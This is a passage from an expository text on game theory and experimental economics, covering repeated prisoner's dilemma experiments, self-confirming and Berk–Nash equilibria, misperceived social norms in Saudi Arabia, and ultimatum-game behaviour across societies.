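One reader simulated the game with agents who could always choose 30, always choose 100, choose at random or follow the punishment rule. Each agent occasionally reconsidered its strategy and was more likely to pick one that had done well. In all ten runs, every agent was choosing 30 within 10,000 steps. The agents started with random strategies, though, so the simulation is evidence about whether a group would adopt the norm. It doesn't show how long a group already following the norm would take to stop.

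Defenders of the example answered that real norms have histories. One imagined a place that was once freezing, where a high setting helped everyone and people had good reason to punish anyone who chose a low one. If the place warmed up slowly, and the taboo covered even talking about the dials, people could keep enforcing the rule after it stopped being useful. Readers also mentioned honour killings, which resemble the dials in that parents kill their own children partly because they expect the community to punish them if they don't.

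The critics are right that nobody should forecast 99 for a new group of prisoners. The prisoners all want the same thing, and a short conversation would be enough to get them to turn the dials down. But an analyst who already knows that a harmful custom exists can learn from the example that the custom may last even if everyone would prefer to be rid of it.

### How much trust cooperation needs

To find out which equilibria people reach, experimenters have mostly used the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Take Fudenberg and Levine's payoffs, and suppose Sheila follows the "grim" strategy, cooperating until Bruce defects and then defecting forever. If he always cooperates, he gets 2/(1 − δ). If he defects now, he gets 3 + δ/(1 − δ), because he earns 3 once and 1 ever after. Cooperating is at least as good if

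2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

No punishment is harsher than grim, so lasting cooperation is not an equilibrium when δ is below a half.

This calculation assumes that Bruce is sure of Sheila's plan. Suppose instead that she might either always defect or play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other person's last move. The table gives Bruce's average payoff per round, with later rounds discounted.

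| Bruce's plan | Sheila plays tit-for-tat | Sheila always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 2 | δ |
| **Always defect** | 3 − 2δ | 1 |

If Bruce thinks Sheila is equally likely to play tit-for-tat or always defect, his expected payoff is (2 + δ)/2 from tit-for-tat and (4 − 2δ)/2 from always defecting. Tit-for-tat is better when δ is above 2/3, and cooperation is then risk dominant. In general, Bruce should play tit-for-tat if he thinks the probability that Sheila will play it is at least (1 − δ)/δ. This threshold is 100 per cent when δ is 0.5, 67 per cent at 0.6, 33 per cent at 0.75 and 11 per cent at 0.9.

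The payoff from cooperating with a defector affects only the second threshold. It doesn't affect the first because no one defects in a cooperative equilibrium. If Bruce got −2 instead of 0 when Sheila cheated him, the first threshold would still be 1/2, but the second would rise to 4/5.

### What people learn when the end is uncertain

Experimenters imitate an open-ended relationship by having a computer continue a series of rounds with probability δ after each one. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 New York University students play between 23 and 77 such series each, with a random new partner for each series. In each round, a student earned 50 points for defecting against a cooperator, 12 for cooperating against a defector, and 25 if both defected. The points for joint cooperation and the value of δ differed between sessions.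 The last two columns of the table show how many students cooperated in the first round of a series.

| δ | Joint cooperation pays | Cooperation is an equilibrium | Cooperation is risk dominant | First series | All series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1/2** | 32 | No | No | 34% | 10% |
| **1/2** | 40 | Yes | No | 54% | 19% |
| **1/2** | 48 | Yes | Yes | 57% | 39% |
| **3/4** | 32 | Yes | No | 34% | 26% |
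| **3/4** | 40 | Yes | Yes | 37% | 61% |
| **3/4** | 48 | Yes | Yes | 57% | 85% |

Beginners hardly responded to δ. A longer expected relationship made no difference to how many cooperated when joint cooperation paid 32 or 48, and fewer cooperated when it paid 40. But after more than a hundred rounds, about 6 per cent of players cooperated where cooperation was not an equilibrium, 22 per cent where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, and 71 per cent where it was both.

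Nash equilibrium is therefore more useful here for ruling out cooperation than for predicting it, because people learn to give up on cooperation when it is not an equilibrium but don't reliably learn to cooperate when it is. Risk dominance is a better predictor, but it doesn't guarantee that people learn to cooperate either. In three of the nine sessions where cooperation was risk dominant, students cooperated less in the last series than in the first.

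*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) later pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. The pooled data suggest that experiments in the 1970s and 1980s found little effect of repetition because people played only one series under each set of conditions. With the payoffs from one of those experiments, raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases predicted cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in the first series, but from 20 to 81 per cent in the fifteenth.

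When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people in the pooled data cooperated about as little as in a single-round dilemma. Cooperation was high only when even a player who doubted the other should have tried it. It was very high in one experiment and very low in another, although it was an equilibrium in both. By Dal Bó and Fréchette's formula, cooperating was worthwhile in the first if a player was at least 5 per cent confident that the other would cooperate. In the second, where a cooperator who met a defector lost eight times what joint cooperation would have gained, the player needed to be 80 per cent confident.

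Luck also affects whether people cooperate. People were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of a series if their previous partner had done so, and about 6 points more likely if the previous series had lasted fifteen rounds instead of five. When people's initial confidence that others will cooperate is close to the level they need to cooperate themselves, a few chance meetings can move one group toward cooperation and a similar group away from it.

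Three plans accounted for most of the behaviour: always defecting, grim and tit-for-tat. Two people playing tit-for-tat are in a Nash equilibrium when δ is high enough, but the equilibrium is not subgame perfect. Suppose δ is 3/4 and Bruce defects once by mistake. If both then stick to tit-for-tat, they take turns defecting, and Sheila gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, which averages 1.7 after discounting. She would average 2 if she ignored the mistake and kept cooperating. Many people therefore seem to rely on a threat that they would be better off not carrying out.

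### Who keeps defecting?

Fudenberg and Levine report that some 10 to 20 per cent of people always defect, even under conditions that strongly favour cooperation. In an experiment that Fudenberg ran with David Rand and Anna Dreber, people who always defected earned substantially less than people who played tit-for-tat.

Selfishness does not seem to explain them either. How much people give in a dictator game is unrelated to whether they cooperate in a repeated dilemma where cooperation is an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust link with risk aversion, patience, gender, personality or training in economics. Intelligence may matter. In one experiment, groups with high test scores learned to cooperate and groups with low scores did not, but only when δ was high. Whether a person cooperated in the first round is the best predictor of their later choices.

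Fudenberg and Levine conclude that people find it hard to learn which plan works because they and their partners have so many to choose from. *Facing the Grim Truth* describes a test that removes part of this difficulty. People played against robots that followed the grim strategy, with payoffs that made cooperation the best choice whenever δ was above 0.5. First-round cooperation rose from 9.5 per cent when δ was 0.1 to 76 per cent when it was 0.7. Cooperation rises much less with δ when people play each other, which suggests that doubts about the partner account for a good part of people's caution. Still, about a quarter of people defected in the first round when δ was 0.7, even though the robot would have cooperated for as long as they did.

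### A known last round

Many relationships end on a known date, as when two people sign a two-year contract. If Bruce and Sheila know they will play exactly ten rounds, they can reason backwards from the last round, as in the centipede game. Game theorists call this backward induction. Neither can reward or punish the other after the tenth round, so both should defect in it. Since they will defect in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, they should defect in the ninth too, and so on back to the first.

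In every Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in every round, because whoever cooperated last could gain by defecting instead. The game therefore tests Nash equilibrium itself, unlike the ultimatum game.

People respond to a fixed end. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found that people cooperated significantly less in series of fixed length than in randomly ending series with the same expected length. But they still cooperate a good deal in fixed series. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether experience reduces this cooperation. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker found in 1986 that people defected earlier as they gained experience, while James Andreoni and John Miller found in 1993 that they defected later.

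Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one, in which students played 20 or 30 series of either four or eight rounds. Cheating was more tempting and being cheated more costly in the "difficult" version than in the "easy" one. The table shows how confident a player should be before preferring grim to always defecting, calculated from Embrey and colleagues' formula.

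| Version | Rounds | Confidence needed | Cooperation in round one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Difficult** | 4 | 85% | Fell with experience |
| **Difficult** | 8 | 39% | Mostly 40–60%, no trend |
| **Easy** | 4 | 41% | Mostly 40–60%, no trend |
| **Easy** | 8 | 19% | Rose to nearly 90% |

A longer series seems to encourage cooperation mainly by making it worth more. Researchers had often supposed that people cooperate more in longer series because they can't reason back through so many rounds, but the difficult eight-round version did not produce more cooperation than the easy four-round one.

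Embrey and colleagues also explain why the earlier findings conflicted. At first, people switch between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most settle on a threshold plan, in which they cooperate until some round, as long as the other player does too, and defect from then on. Learning to follow such a plan makes people cooperate more in the early rounds, but people who already use one gradually start defecting earlier. Average cooperation can therefore rise or fall, depending on which change is faster.

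Cooperation unravels as backward induction suggests, but very slowly. In the easy eight-round version, cooperation dropped off after round six in the early series and after round four or five in the later ones. After thirty series, cooperation in round one had not begun to fall. When Embrey and colleagues simulated much longer experience, cooperation kept declining but could remain well above zero.

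The payoffs used earlier show why people have little reason to start defecting sooner. Suppose Bruce plans to start defecting in round seven of eight and considers starting in round six instead. He gains 1 if Sheila plans to start in round six or seven. He loses 1 if she plans to start later or not at all, because he gives up a round of cooperation and gets nothing in return. He should therefore wait unless most people plan to start in round six or seven.

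### Why cooperation survives until near the end

In 1982 David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that cooperation can be part of an equilibrium in the finite dilemma if players are slightly unsure what sort of person they face. Suppose Bruce thinks there is some chance that Sheila follows the grim strategy out of habit, and otherwise expects her to defect from the start. Over ten rounds, he could cooperate until she defects or the tenth round arrives, and defect from then on. This earns him 21 if she follows grim and 9 if she doesn't. Always defecting earns him 12 if she follows grim and 10 if she doesn't. The first plan is better on average if the chance that she follows grim is above 10 per cent.

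A calculating Sheila can take advantage of this. If she acts like a person of habit until the last round, and Bruce keeps cooperating, she earns at least 19, compared with at most 12 if she defects at once and reveals that she is calculating. So a few people of habit, or just the suspicion that there are some, can change what everyone else does for most of the game.

Halpern's explanation for cooperation is that counting rounds takes effort. The best response to tit-for-tat is to copy it until the last round and then defect, which requires keeping count. If remembering the count takes any effort and the last round is far enough away, the discounted gain from one final defection is not worth it. This explanation may fit a long relationship better than a laboratory series of eight or ten rounds, where people clearly keep count and mostly defect at the end.

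*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proposes an equilibrium concept for people who choose a general way of behaving rather than a separate action for each round. Each player decides how reliably to follow grim, and the same reliability applies in every round, so nobody can plan to cheat only at the end. A slip is then equally likely in any round and on average forfeits half of the remaining cooperation. With H rounds, following grim perfectly is an equilibrium if H − 1 times the gain from joint cooperation over joint defection is at least twice the gain from cheating a cooperator. In the experiment by Embrey and colleagues, this requires at least three rounds in the easy version and six in the difficult one. Only the difficult four-round version has too few rounds, and that is where cooperation declined. But the condition leaves out the loss from being cheated,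 and it does not explain why people cooperated much more in the easy eight-round version than in the difficult one.

None of these explanations easily accounts for an effect that Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006) found in ten-round dilemmas in *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games*. Some people received a sure payment each round, such as 10.5 cents for joint cooperation, while others received a lottery with the same average value, such as a 10.5 per cent chance of a dollar. Both groups could see exactly what their partners had done. Over twenty series of ten rounds, people who received sure payments learned to cooperate in the early rounds, while those who received lotteries hardly learned to cooperate at all.

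Noise had the opposite effect on people who changed partners every round. They learned to defect whether payments were certain or decided by lottery, but cooperation fell to about 10 per cent within 20 rounds with certain payments and took about 180 rounds to fall that far with lotteries. Showing people the lottery results without paying them accordingly made little difference, so the randomness of the rewards seems to have slowed learning. In a lasting relationship, one person's slow learning also slows the other's, because cooperating earns little until the other person has learned to cooperate too.

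## What experience does not reveal: beliefs about untried actions

If Bruce and Sheila have both worked hard every week for ten years, Bruce still can't tell whether she would punish a lapse or forgive it, and he would learn nothing more about this from another ten years of hard work.

Fudenberg and Levine point out that when people choose at the same time in a single round, they can learn what their other actions would have earned. If Bruce sees Sheila's coin in matching pennies, he can work out what he would have earned by showing the other side of his own. But when one person's move responds to another's, people see only the response to the move that was made. They can therefore keep a false belief about an action they never take, however much experience they have.

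### Self-confirming equilibrium

Levine and Fudenberg (1993) named and defined this situation in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. The beliefs may be wrong about what others would do in circumstances that never arise. In a Nash equilibrium, beliefs must be right about those circumstances too.

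*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) illustrates the idea with a much simplified model of American inflation. A policymaker chooses high or low inflation. A single consumer, who represents the public, sees this choice and then chooses high or low unemployment. The policymaker gets 2 for low unemployment and 1 for low inflation, which gives the following totals.

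| | Low unemployment | High unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Low inflation** | 3 | 1 |
| **High inflation** | 2 | 0 |

The consumer prefers low unemployment whatever the inflation rate, so a policymaker who understood this would choose low inflation and get a payoff of 3. But suppose the policymaker believes that low inflation would cause high unemployment. Low inflation then seems to be worth 1 and high inflation 2, so the policymaker chooses high inflation. Unemployment is low, as expected, and the payoff is 2. (Fudenberg and Levine print 1, but their own payoffs add up to 2.) The policymaker repeats this choice every year, so they gather evidence only about high inflation and never see any that would correct their mistaken belief about low inflation.

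High inflation can also be the outcome of a Nash equilibrium, but for a different reason.

| Concept | What the consumer would do after low inflation | What the policymaker expects | Can high inflation last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | Choose high unemployment | High unemployment | Yes |
| **Subgame perfect** | Choose low unemployment | Low unemployment | No |
| **Self-confirming** | Choose low unemployment | High unemployment | Yes |

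In the Nash version, the consumer plans to respond to low inflation by choosing unemployment that she dislikes, an empty threat like the responder's in the small bargaining game. The self-confirming version requires only that the policymaker not know how the consumer would respond, which is much easier to believe. An adviser who recommended low inflation would be wrong in the Nash version and right in the self-confirming one, though the historical record would look the same in both.

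In two-player games where both players have correct beliefs about any chance events, every outcome of a self-confirming equilibrium is also the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, as long as one person fills each role. The outcomes can differ when many people fill the same role. Suppose many countries face the same choice and each policymaker looks only at their own country's record. Some believe low inflation is harmless, choose it and get a payoff of 3, while others fear it, avoid it and get 2. This mixture can last, but it isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the second group would switch if they knew what the first group knows.

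Fudenberg and Levine also use the idea to reinterpret two experiments. They separate the money that people knowingly give up from the money they lose because they don't know how others would respond. In the ultimatum game, proposers unknowingly lost three to five times as much as responders knowingly gave up by refusing offers. In the centipede game, players who stopped too early lost seven times as much as generous players gave away at the end. People seem to lose more money through ignorance than through spite or kindness. But people in such experiments typically play only about ten rounds, so the losses partly reflect a lack of practice.

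### Was the Federal Reserve stuck?

The US Federal Reserve's long-held belief that higher inflation would permanently lower unemployment looks like a self-confirming equilibrium. But an equilibrium does not change over time, and American inflation accelerated in the 1970s and fell sharply in the 1980s.

*Shocks and Government Beliefs* (Sargent, Williams and Zha, 2006), the source of the simple game, explains the history with beliefs that keep changing. In its model, the authorities re-estimate the trade-off between inflation and unemployment as data arrive. Economic shocks in the 1970s distorted the estimates and led to high inflation, and by the early 1980s the authorities had learned enough to bring it down. They could learn because inflation varies even under a bad policy, which gave them some evidence about the alternative.

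Other economists disagree about what the equilibrium was. In the model of *Why Inflation Rose and Fell*, the self-confirming equilibrium has low inflation, and the 1970s were a long departure from it, during which policymakers underestimated both the natural rate of unemployment and the persistence of inflation. *Escaping Nash and Volatile Inflation*, a Bank of England paper, adds that such models omit the revolution in how monetary policy is understood and in the institutions that set it. The simple game therefore illustrates well how a false belief can last, but it does not accurately describe what happened in the 1970s.

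### What would correct the belief

The policymaker could try low inflation. Suppose the policymaker thinks there is a chance q that it would leave unemployment low, and that one trial would settle the matter. If it does, the policymaker gains 1 in every period from then on, which is worth 1/(1 − δ). If it doesn't, the trial costs 1 once. Trying is worthwhile if

q/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − q, which means q ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

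A policymaker who cares only about the present (δ = 0) needs to be 50 per cent confident that a trial will succeed before running it. A more patient one (δ = 0.9) needs to be only 9 per cent confident. But if the loss from a failed trial were 10 instead of 1, the patient policymaker would also need to be 50 per cent confident.

Real trials are less conclusive. Fudenberg and Levine simulated someone choosing between an old policy that always pays 0 and a new one that pays 1 when it succeeds and −1 when it fails. The person initially expects the new policy to succeed 40 per cent of the time, but it actually succeeds 60 per cent of the time. With δ at 0.5, the person never tries it. With δ at 0.9, the person tries it but uses it only about half the time (after discounting), because a few early failures can make them abandon it permanently. If the new policy actually succeeds 95 per cent of the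 time, that share rises to 97 per cent.

People who avoid a good policy because they believe it is bad tend to learn of their mistake quickly or never. The opposite mistake, adopting a bad policy believing it is good, is easier to discover because using the policy produces evidence against it.

*Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) proved that if people live long and are very patient, their behaviour in the long run comes close to a Nash equilibrium. Yet even patient people may keep false beliefs about what happens two steps away from normal behaviour. For example, the Babylonian code of Hammurabi settled some accusations by whether a person survived in the river, which relied on the belief that the guilty were more likely to drown. If people believed instead that lightning strikes criminals, a few thefts would be enough to show them they were wrong. The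 belief about the river is tested only after someone departs from normal behaviour and someone else responds with an accusation, so there is much less evidence about it.

How easily people can learn from small experiments also matters. Firms change their prices often and soon see the effect on profits, so they are unlikely to keep a bad price for long. A government that makes its taxes slightly less redistributive may wait years for any effect on output, and by then many other things have changed.

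A small experiment can also mislead. Two countries might grant monopolies to foreign investors because both believe the investors would otherwise leave. If one country stops, the investors move to the other, which seems to confirm the belief. If both stopped, the investors would stay, and each country would get a payoff of 3 instead of 1.

People can sometimes correct a belief without testing it themselves, as the passengers on Flight 93 did by telephone. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine study another way, in which players use what they know about each other's payoffs. A policymaker who knew that the consumer dislikes unemployment could work out that the consumer wouldn't choose it after low inflation. This reasoning works in a game with two moves, but in longer games, knowing each other's payoffs supports only a few steps of it. Long relationships are the hardest case because they allow so many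 plans.

### Norms that nobody tests

A man may think his neighbours would look down on him if his wife took a job outside the home. If she stays at home, nobody comments, and he may never find out whether he is right. He also sees few other wives going out to work, which is what he would expect if most men disapproved. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately hold one view and wrongly think that most others hold the opposite.

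Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, looked for this among 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The men came in groups of about 30 from the same area, and each knew 15 of the others on average. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess. The average guess was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent of the men guessed too low.

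The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their group. All the men could choose between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service for women. Three to five months later, the researchers reached about three-quarters of the original sample by telephone.

| | Men who saw no figure | Men who saw the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| **Signed wife up for the job service** | 23.5% | 32.0% |
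| **Wife had since applied for a job outside the home** | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| **Wife had since had an interview for one** | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| **Wife worked outside the home** | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| **Would sign wife up for driving lessons** | 65.3% | 76.4% |

The difference in employment is not statistically significant, but the others are. Sign-ups rose from 21 to 34 per cent among men who had not guessed too high. They did not rise among men who had guessed too high, though the sample is too small to be sure that the two groups responded differently.

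In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Of the women given no information about men's views, 18 per cent chose the malls. Telling women that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home raised this share by 15 percentage points.

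The men might have expressed more support than they felt. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues gave one group in the national survey three statements about the labour market and another group the same three plus the one about women. Everyone reported only how many statements they agreed with, so nobody had to reveal a view on any single statement. The difference between the two groups' averages implied 80 per cent support, almost the same as in the direct question. In a later survey, men who very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives underestimated support by 40 points on average, while those who discussed it very often underestimated it by only 4. Men may stay mistaken because they don't discuss the subject, but they may also avoid discussing it because they expect disapproval.

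These results fit a self-confirming equilibrium well, with two reservations. The average man thought most of the others in the room agreed with him, so he was wrong only about the size of the majority. The study also measured opinions rather than what happens to a man whose wife goes out to work, and a disapproving minority could still make his life unpleasant. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University, largely reproduced the underestimation but found markedly different patterns in answers to questions about the effect on the family. People may support a woman's right to work and still have doubts about the consequences.

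The hundred prisoners with their dials also kept up a custom that they all disliked, but they were right to expect punishment for disobeying. Telling them what the others privately wanted would not have made it safe for one of them to disobey. Anyone trying to end a harmful custom therefore needs to know whether the punishment people fear would really come. If it wouldn't, telling people the results of an opinion poll may do a lot to end the custom.

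### Learning with the wrong model

The people described so far were wrong only about actions they hadn't tried, but people can also misunderstand what they see every day. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) models people who don't consider the true explanation. However much they learn, they can only settle on the explanation that best fits what they see, among those they do consider.

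In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player chooses a best response to their beliefs, and those beliefs contain only the best-fitting explanations, given how everyone behaves. For one person with no private information, the misfit of an explanation θ is

K(θ) = Σₓ σ(x) Σᵧ Q(y | x) ln [Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x)],

where σ(x) is how often the person takes action x, Q(y | x) is the true chance that result y follows, and Q_θ(y | x) is the chance according to θ. The misfit is zero if θ gives the right chances for every action the person takes. Untried actions don't count.

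For example, an instructor praises or criticises students after a first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent, and the instructor has no influence on them. Students who did unusually badly will usually do better next time, and those who did unusually well will usually do worse. The instructor doesn't consider that these changes would happen anyway and attributes every change to praise or criticism.

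Suppose performances follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the instructor honestly praises everything above 0. Students improve by 0.8 on average after criticism and decline by 0.8 after praise. The instructor concludes that criticism works and uses it more, limited only by the damage to their reputation from criticising good work. If that damage is 1.81 times the student's score, the instructor ends up praising only performances above 1, the best 16 per cent. Criticism then seems to raise the next score by 0.29, and praise seems to lower it by 1.53.

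Unlike the policymaker, the instructor regularly tries both actions, so more experience of this kind doesn't help. Tossing a coin to decide between praise and criticism would help, because each would then follow equally good performances on average, and the average change after each would be zero.

A wrong model can also be harmless. Suppose unemployment averages 6 per cent and falls by half a point for each point of inflation above what the public expected. The government wants to minimise the sum of the squares of inflation and unemployment, but it thinks unemployment depends on total inflation rather than on unexpected inflation. It settles on 3 per cent inflation. A government that knew the truth, and took the public's expectations as given, would also choose 3 per cent.

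### Rescue or replacement?

Both concepts keep the first of Mailath's heroic assumptions, that people do what is best given their expectations, and weaken the second, so Nash equilibrium becomes a special case. When a player's possible explanations include the truth, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium if only the truth fits the evidence, and a self-confirming equilibrium if other explanations fit it too. The fully cursed buyer, who ignores what Sheila's willingness to sell reveals about her car, is another special case.

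Esponda and Pouzo proved that, under some technical conditions, every game with finitely many actions and results has a Berk–Nash equilibrium, and that if learners' behaviour settles, it settles on such an equilibrium. They did not prove that it will settle. Their result concerns people at the end of a learning process, so we can infer little from it about newcomers.

This keeps the idea of equilibrium useful for an analyst who wants to know which patterns of behaviour can last. Looking for a state that nobody has reason to leave still makes sense, and in many two-player games the possible outcomes are the same as under Nash equilibrium. But if the analyst wants to know what would happen after a change in policy, this comes closer to replacing Nash equilibrium, which includes correct expectations about untried actions that experience doesn't supply. *Learning and Equilibrium* (2009) makes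 a similar distinction. If people see each other's whole strategies after every round, learning can settle only at a Nash equilibrium, but if they don't, it can settle elsewhere.

This extra freedom is a weakness because theorists who can choose which false beliefs people hold can explain a great deal after the fact, much as they could by choosing people's payoffs. The Saudi study avoids this problem because the researchers measured the beliefs and then changed them. Both theories also usually leave out people's influence on each other's future behaviour, as do the evolutionary models that Mailath questioned, so neither fully describes Bruce and Sheila after ten years together.

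## Beliefs and habits brought from other situations

Newcomers have no shared history with each other, but they bring habits and expectations from other situations that looked similar. Mailath credits Andrew Postlewaite and Larry Samuelson with the observation that life contains no one-shot games and no "last and final offers". An employer who calls a wage offer final will often improve it, and a customer who walks out of a shop can come back tomorrow. People's rules of thumb suit these conditions, so in an experiment that really does end after one move, the rules will work badly until people have had time to adjust.

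A newcomer who plays far from equilibrium may therefore be playing well, but in a different game.

### The ultimatum game

The best-studied example is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a division of some money, and a responder either accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. If both care only about money, then in the subgame perfect equilibrium the proposer offers the smallest amount the rules allow and the responder accepts.

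Students play quite differently. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) report in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* that students' most common offer is almost always half and their average offer is 40 to 45 per cent. Responders refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time.

Given those refusals, even a selfish proposer should offer a substantial share. Offering $2 out of $10 earns the proposer $8 half the time, or $4 on average, while an even split that the responder is sure to accept earns $5. The dictator game, in which the other person cannot refuse, shows what people give when they don't have to fear refusal. The most common gift is nothing, but the average is 20 to 30 per cent of the money. Generosity could therefore account for roughly half of the average ultimatum offer, or somewhat more, and fear of refusal for the rest.

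The responders' behaviour is harder to explain, since someone who refuses $2 from a stranger they will never meet again gives up the money for no material gain. Experimenters have raised the stakes to as much as three months' income without changing the basic results, and some responders refuse a fifth of $400. People often don't change their behaviour systematically when they repeat the experiment, either.

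### Fifteen small societies

Nearly all of this evidence came from university students. So twelve field researchers took the games to 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, nomadic herders and slash-and-burn farmers. No society matched the prediction for selfish players, but the societies differed from each other far more than groups of students do. Average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from about a quarter of the sum to well over half.

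People tended to share more in societies that were more involved in markets and where everyday life rewarded cooperation more. Individual traits such as age, sex and wealth did not consistently predict what people did, within or across societies.

In many places, people played the game as if it were a situation they already knew. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who divide each catch by strict rules, made the most generous offers. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, proposers often offered more than half, and responders often refused. In these societies, accepting a large gift creates an obligation to repay it. A habit of being careful with gifts explains why someone would turn down 60 per cent of a sum of money more easily than greed or a love of equal shares does.

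The comparison shows that much of how students play this game is not universal. But it covers only 15 societies and has no random assignment, so it can't show that markets or cooperative work made people more generous.

### Habit, fairness or slow learning?

Gale and colleagues think responders refuse low offers partly out of habit. In ordinary bargaining, a refusal can earn someone a reputation for toughness, or it may mean that the buyer will look elsewhere. An ultimatum in a laboratory looks enough like these situations to trigger the same response. Binmore, whom Andreozzi quotes, compares such people to a sailor who steps ashore and still rolls with the waves.

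Responders may instead dislike unfair treatment, in which case they are acting on their preferences, not making a mistake. Participants often give this explanation themselves, and people who share their money in dictator games provide some support for it. Gale and colleagues accept that the feelings are real, but object that a theorist who can choose the notion of fairness can justify a very wide range of outcomes without explaining where that notion came from. In an earlier bargaining experiment, Binmore and his co-workers used random initial practice to steer groups towards different equilibria. Afterwards, the typical claim in a group's equilibrium predicted very well the claim its members called fair.

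Behaviour in the "best-shot" game is also hard to explain by a fixed taste for fairness. Two people can each pay for something that benefits both, but a second payment adds nothing. The first player either pays or leaves it to the second. If only the second pays, the first gets 3.7 and the second gets 0.4. If neither pays, both get nothing. The second player can therefore give up only 0.4 to deprive the first of 3.7. Anyone who refuses unfair offers in the ultimatum game should be at least as ready to refuse to pay here. Yet Vesna Prasnikar and Alvin Roth found that people's behaviour was consistent with the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the second player pays.

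Gale and colleagues attribute the difference between the games to how often the other person must refuse before the first player changes her behaviour. In the best-shot game, a first player who pays gets only 0.4, so she should leave the payment to the other person unless he refuses more than 89 per cent of the time. In the ultimatum game over 4 euros, first players stop making low offers if responders refuse them a third of the time, and responders then have little reason to change. In the best-shot game, first players keep leaving the payment to the other person, who learns to make it.

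The same researchers also simulated slow learning by players dividing 40 units, and the final offers depended on the responders' starting habits. Offers ended at 3 units when responders began by accepting anything from 3 units up, and at 10 when they began by insisting on 10 or a little more.

But 10 units is only a quarter of the total, well short of what students offer. Even when Gale and colleagues had up to 95 per cent of players who misread the game insist on an even split, the final offers hardly changed. They suggest that real experiments are too short for offers to have fallen that far. That may be right, but slow learning would then explain only why offers stay high. Imported habit is a good candidate to explain why they start near half. Neither explains the generosity of dictators quite as well, because sharing costs a dictator money every time.

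If generosity is only a habit from outside the laboratory, people might lose it after taking part in many experiments. Medda, Pelligra and Reggiani (2016), in *Does Experience Affect Fairness and Reciprocity in Lab Experiments?*, compared 67 people in Cologne who had taken part in at least 15 experiments (31 on average) with 67 who had taken part in one to five. Both groups played the dictator game, the ultimatum game and two others, and their behaviour did not differ significantly. However, Medda and colleagues also describe two earlier studies of experience with similar games specifically, and in both the experienced people were less generous. People may unlearn a habit only in the kind of game where it costs them money.

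### Teaching people a habit

Experimenters can test whether people carry habits from one game to another by creating the habits themselves. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand had 96 people at Harvard's laboratory play about fifty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in one of two environments. In both, players got 4 each if they both cooperated and 1 each if they both defected, and a cooperator whose partner defected got nothing.

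| | Cooperative environment | Uncooperative environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff for defecting against a cooperator** | 5 | 6 |
| **Chance of another round with the same partner** | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| **Chance needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium** | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| **Later gift in the dictator game** | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| **Later return of money in the trust game** | 33.7% | 22.1% |

People in the first environment learned to cooperate, and people in the second learned to defect. Both groups then played several single-round games with people whose earlier behaviour they didn't know. In one of these, the trust game, one person can hand over money, which the experimenter triples, and the other decides how much to give back. People from the cooperative environment were more generous in both games. The effect on ultimatum offers was smaller, as we would expect if fear of refusal keeps offers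 high in either case.

Expectations about the other person can't easily explain the dictators' behaviour, because the recipient does nothing. Peysakhovich and Rand repeated this part online with 237 Americans, whose gifts went to people who had not taken part in the first stage. Dictators gave 27.4 per cent after the cooperative environment and 16.5 per cent after the other one. The experience seems to have changed what people wanted to do as well as what they expected, so it is harder to treat habit and fairness as rival explanations.

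Students in dictator games usually give away 20 to 30 per cent of the money, so the uncooperative group in the Harvard experiment looks like the unusual one. The students may have arrived with a cooperative habit that fifty rounds of defection weakened. The comparison is rough, and the experiment had only three sessions of each kind.

In a second experiment, people from the cooperative environment were also more willing to pay to punish selfishness. *From good institutions to good norms* found a narrower effect. Participants who had played in groups where a central authority punished people who didn't contribute later gave more in a dictator game than participants from groups without punishment. They were not significantly more inclined to punish others themselves, except indirectly, through their greater generosity.

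### Is cooperation the intuitive choice?

In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak proposed that people cooperate by intuition because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life, and become more selfish when they stop to think. Rand and his colleagues later called this the social heuristics hypothesis. It implies that people cooperate more when they must decide quickly.

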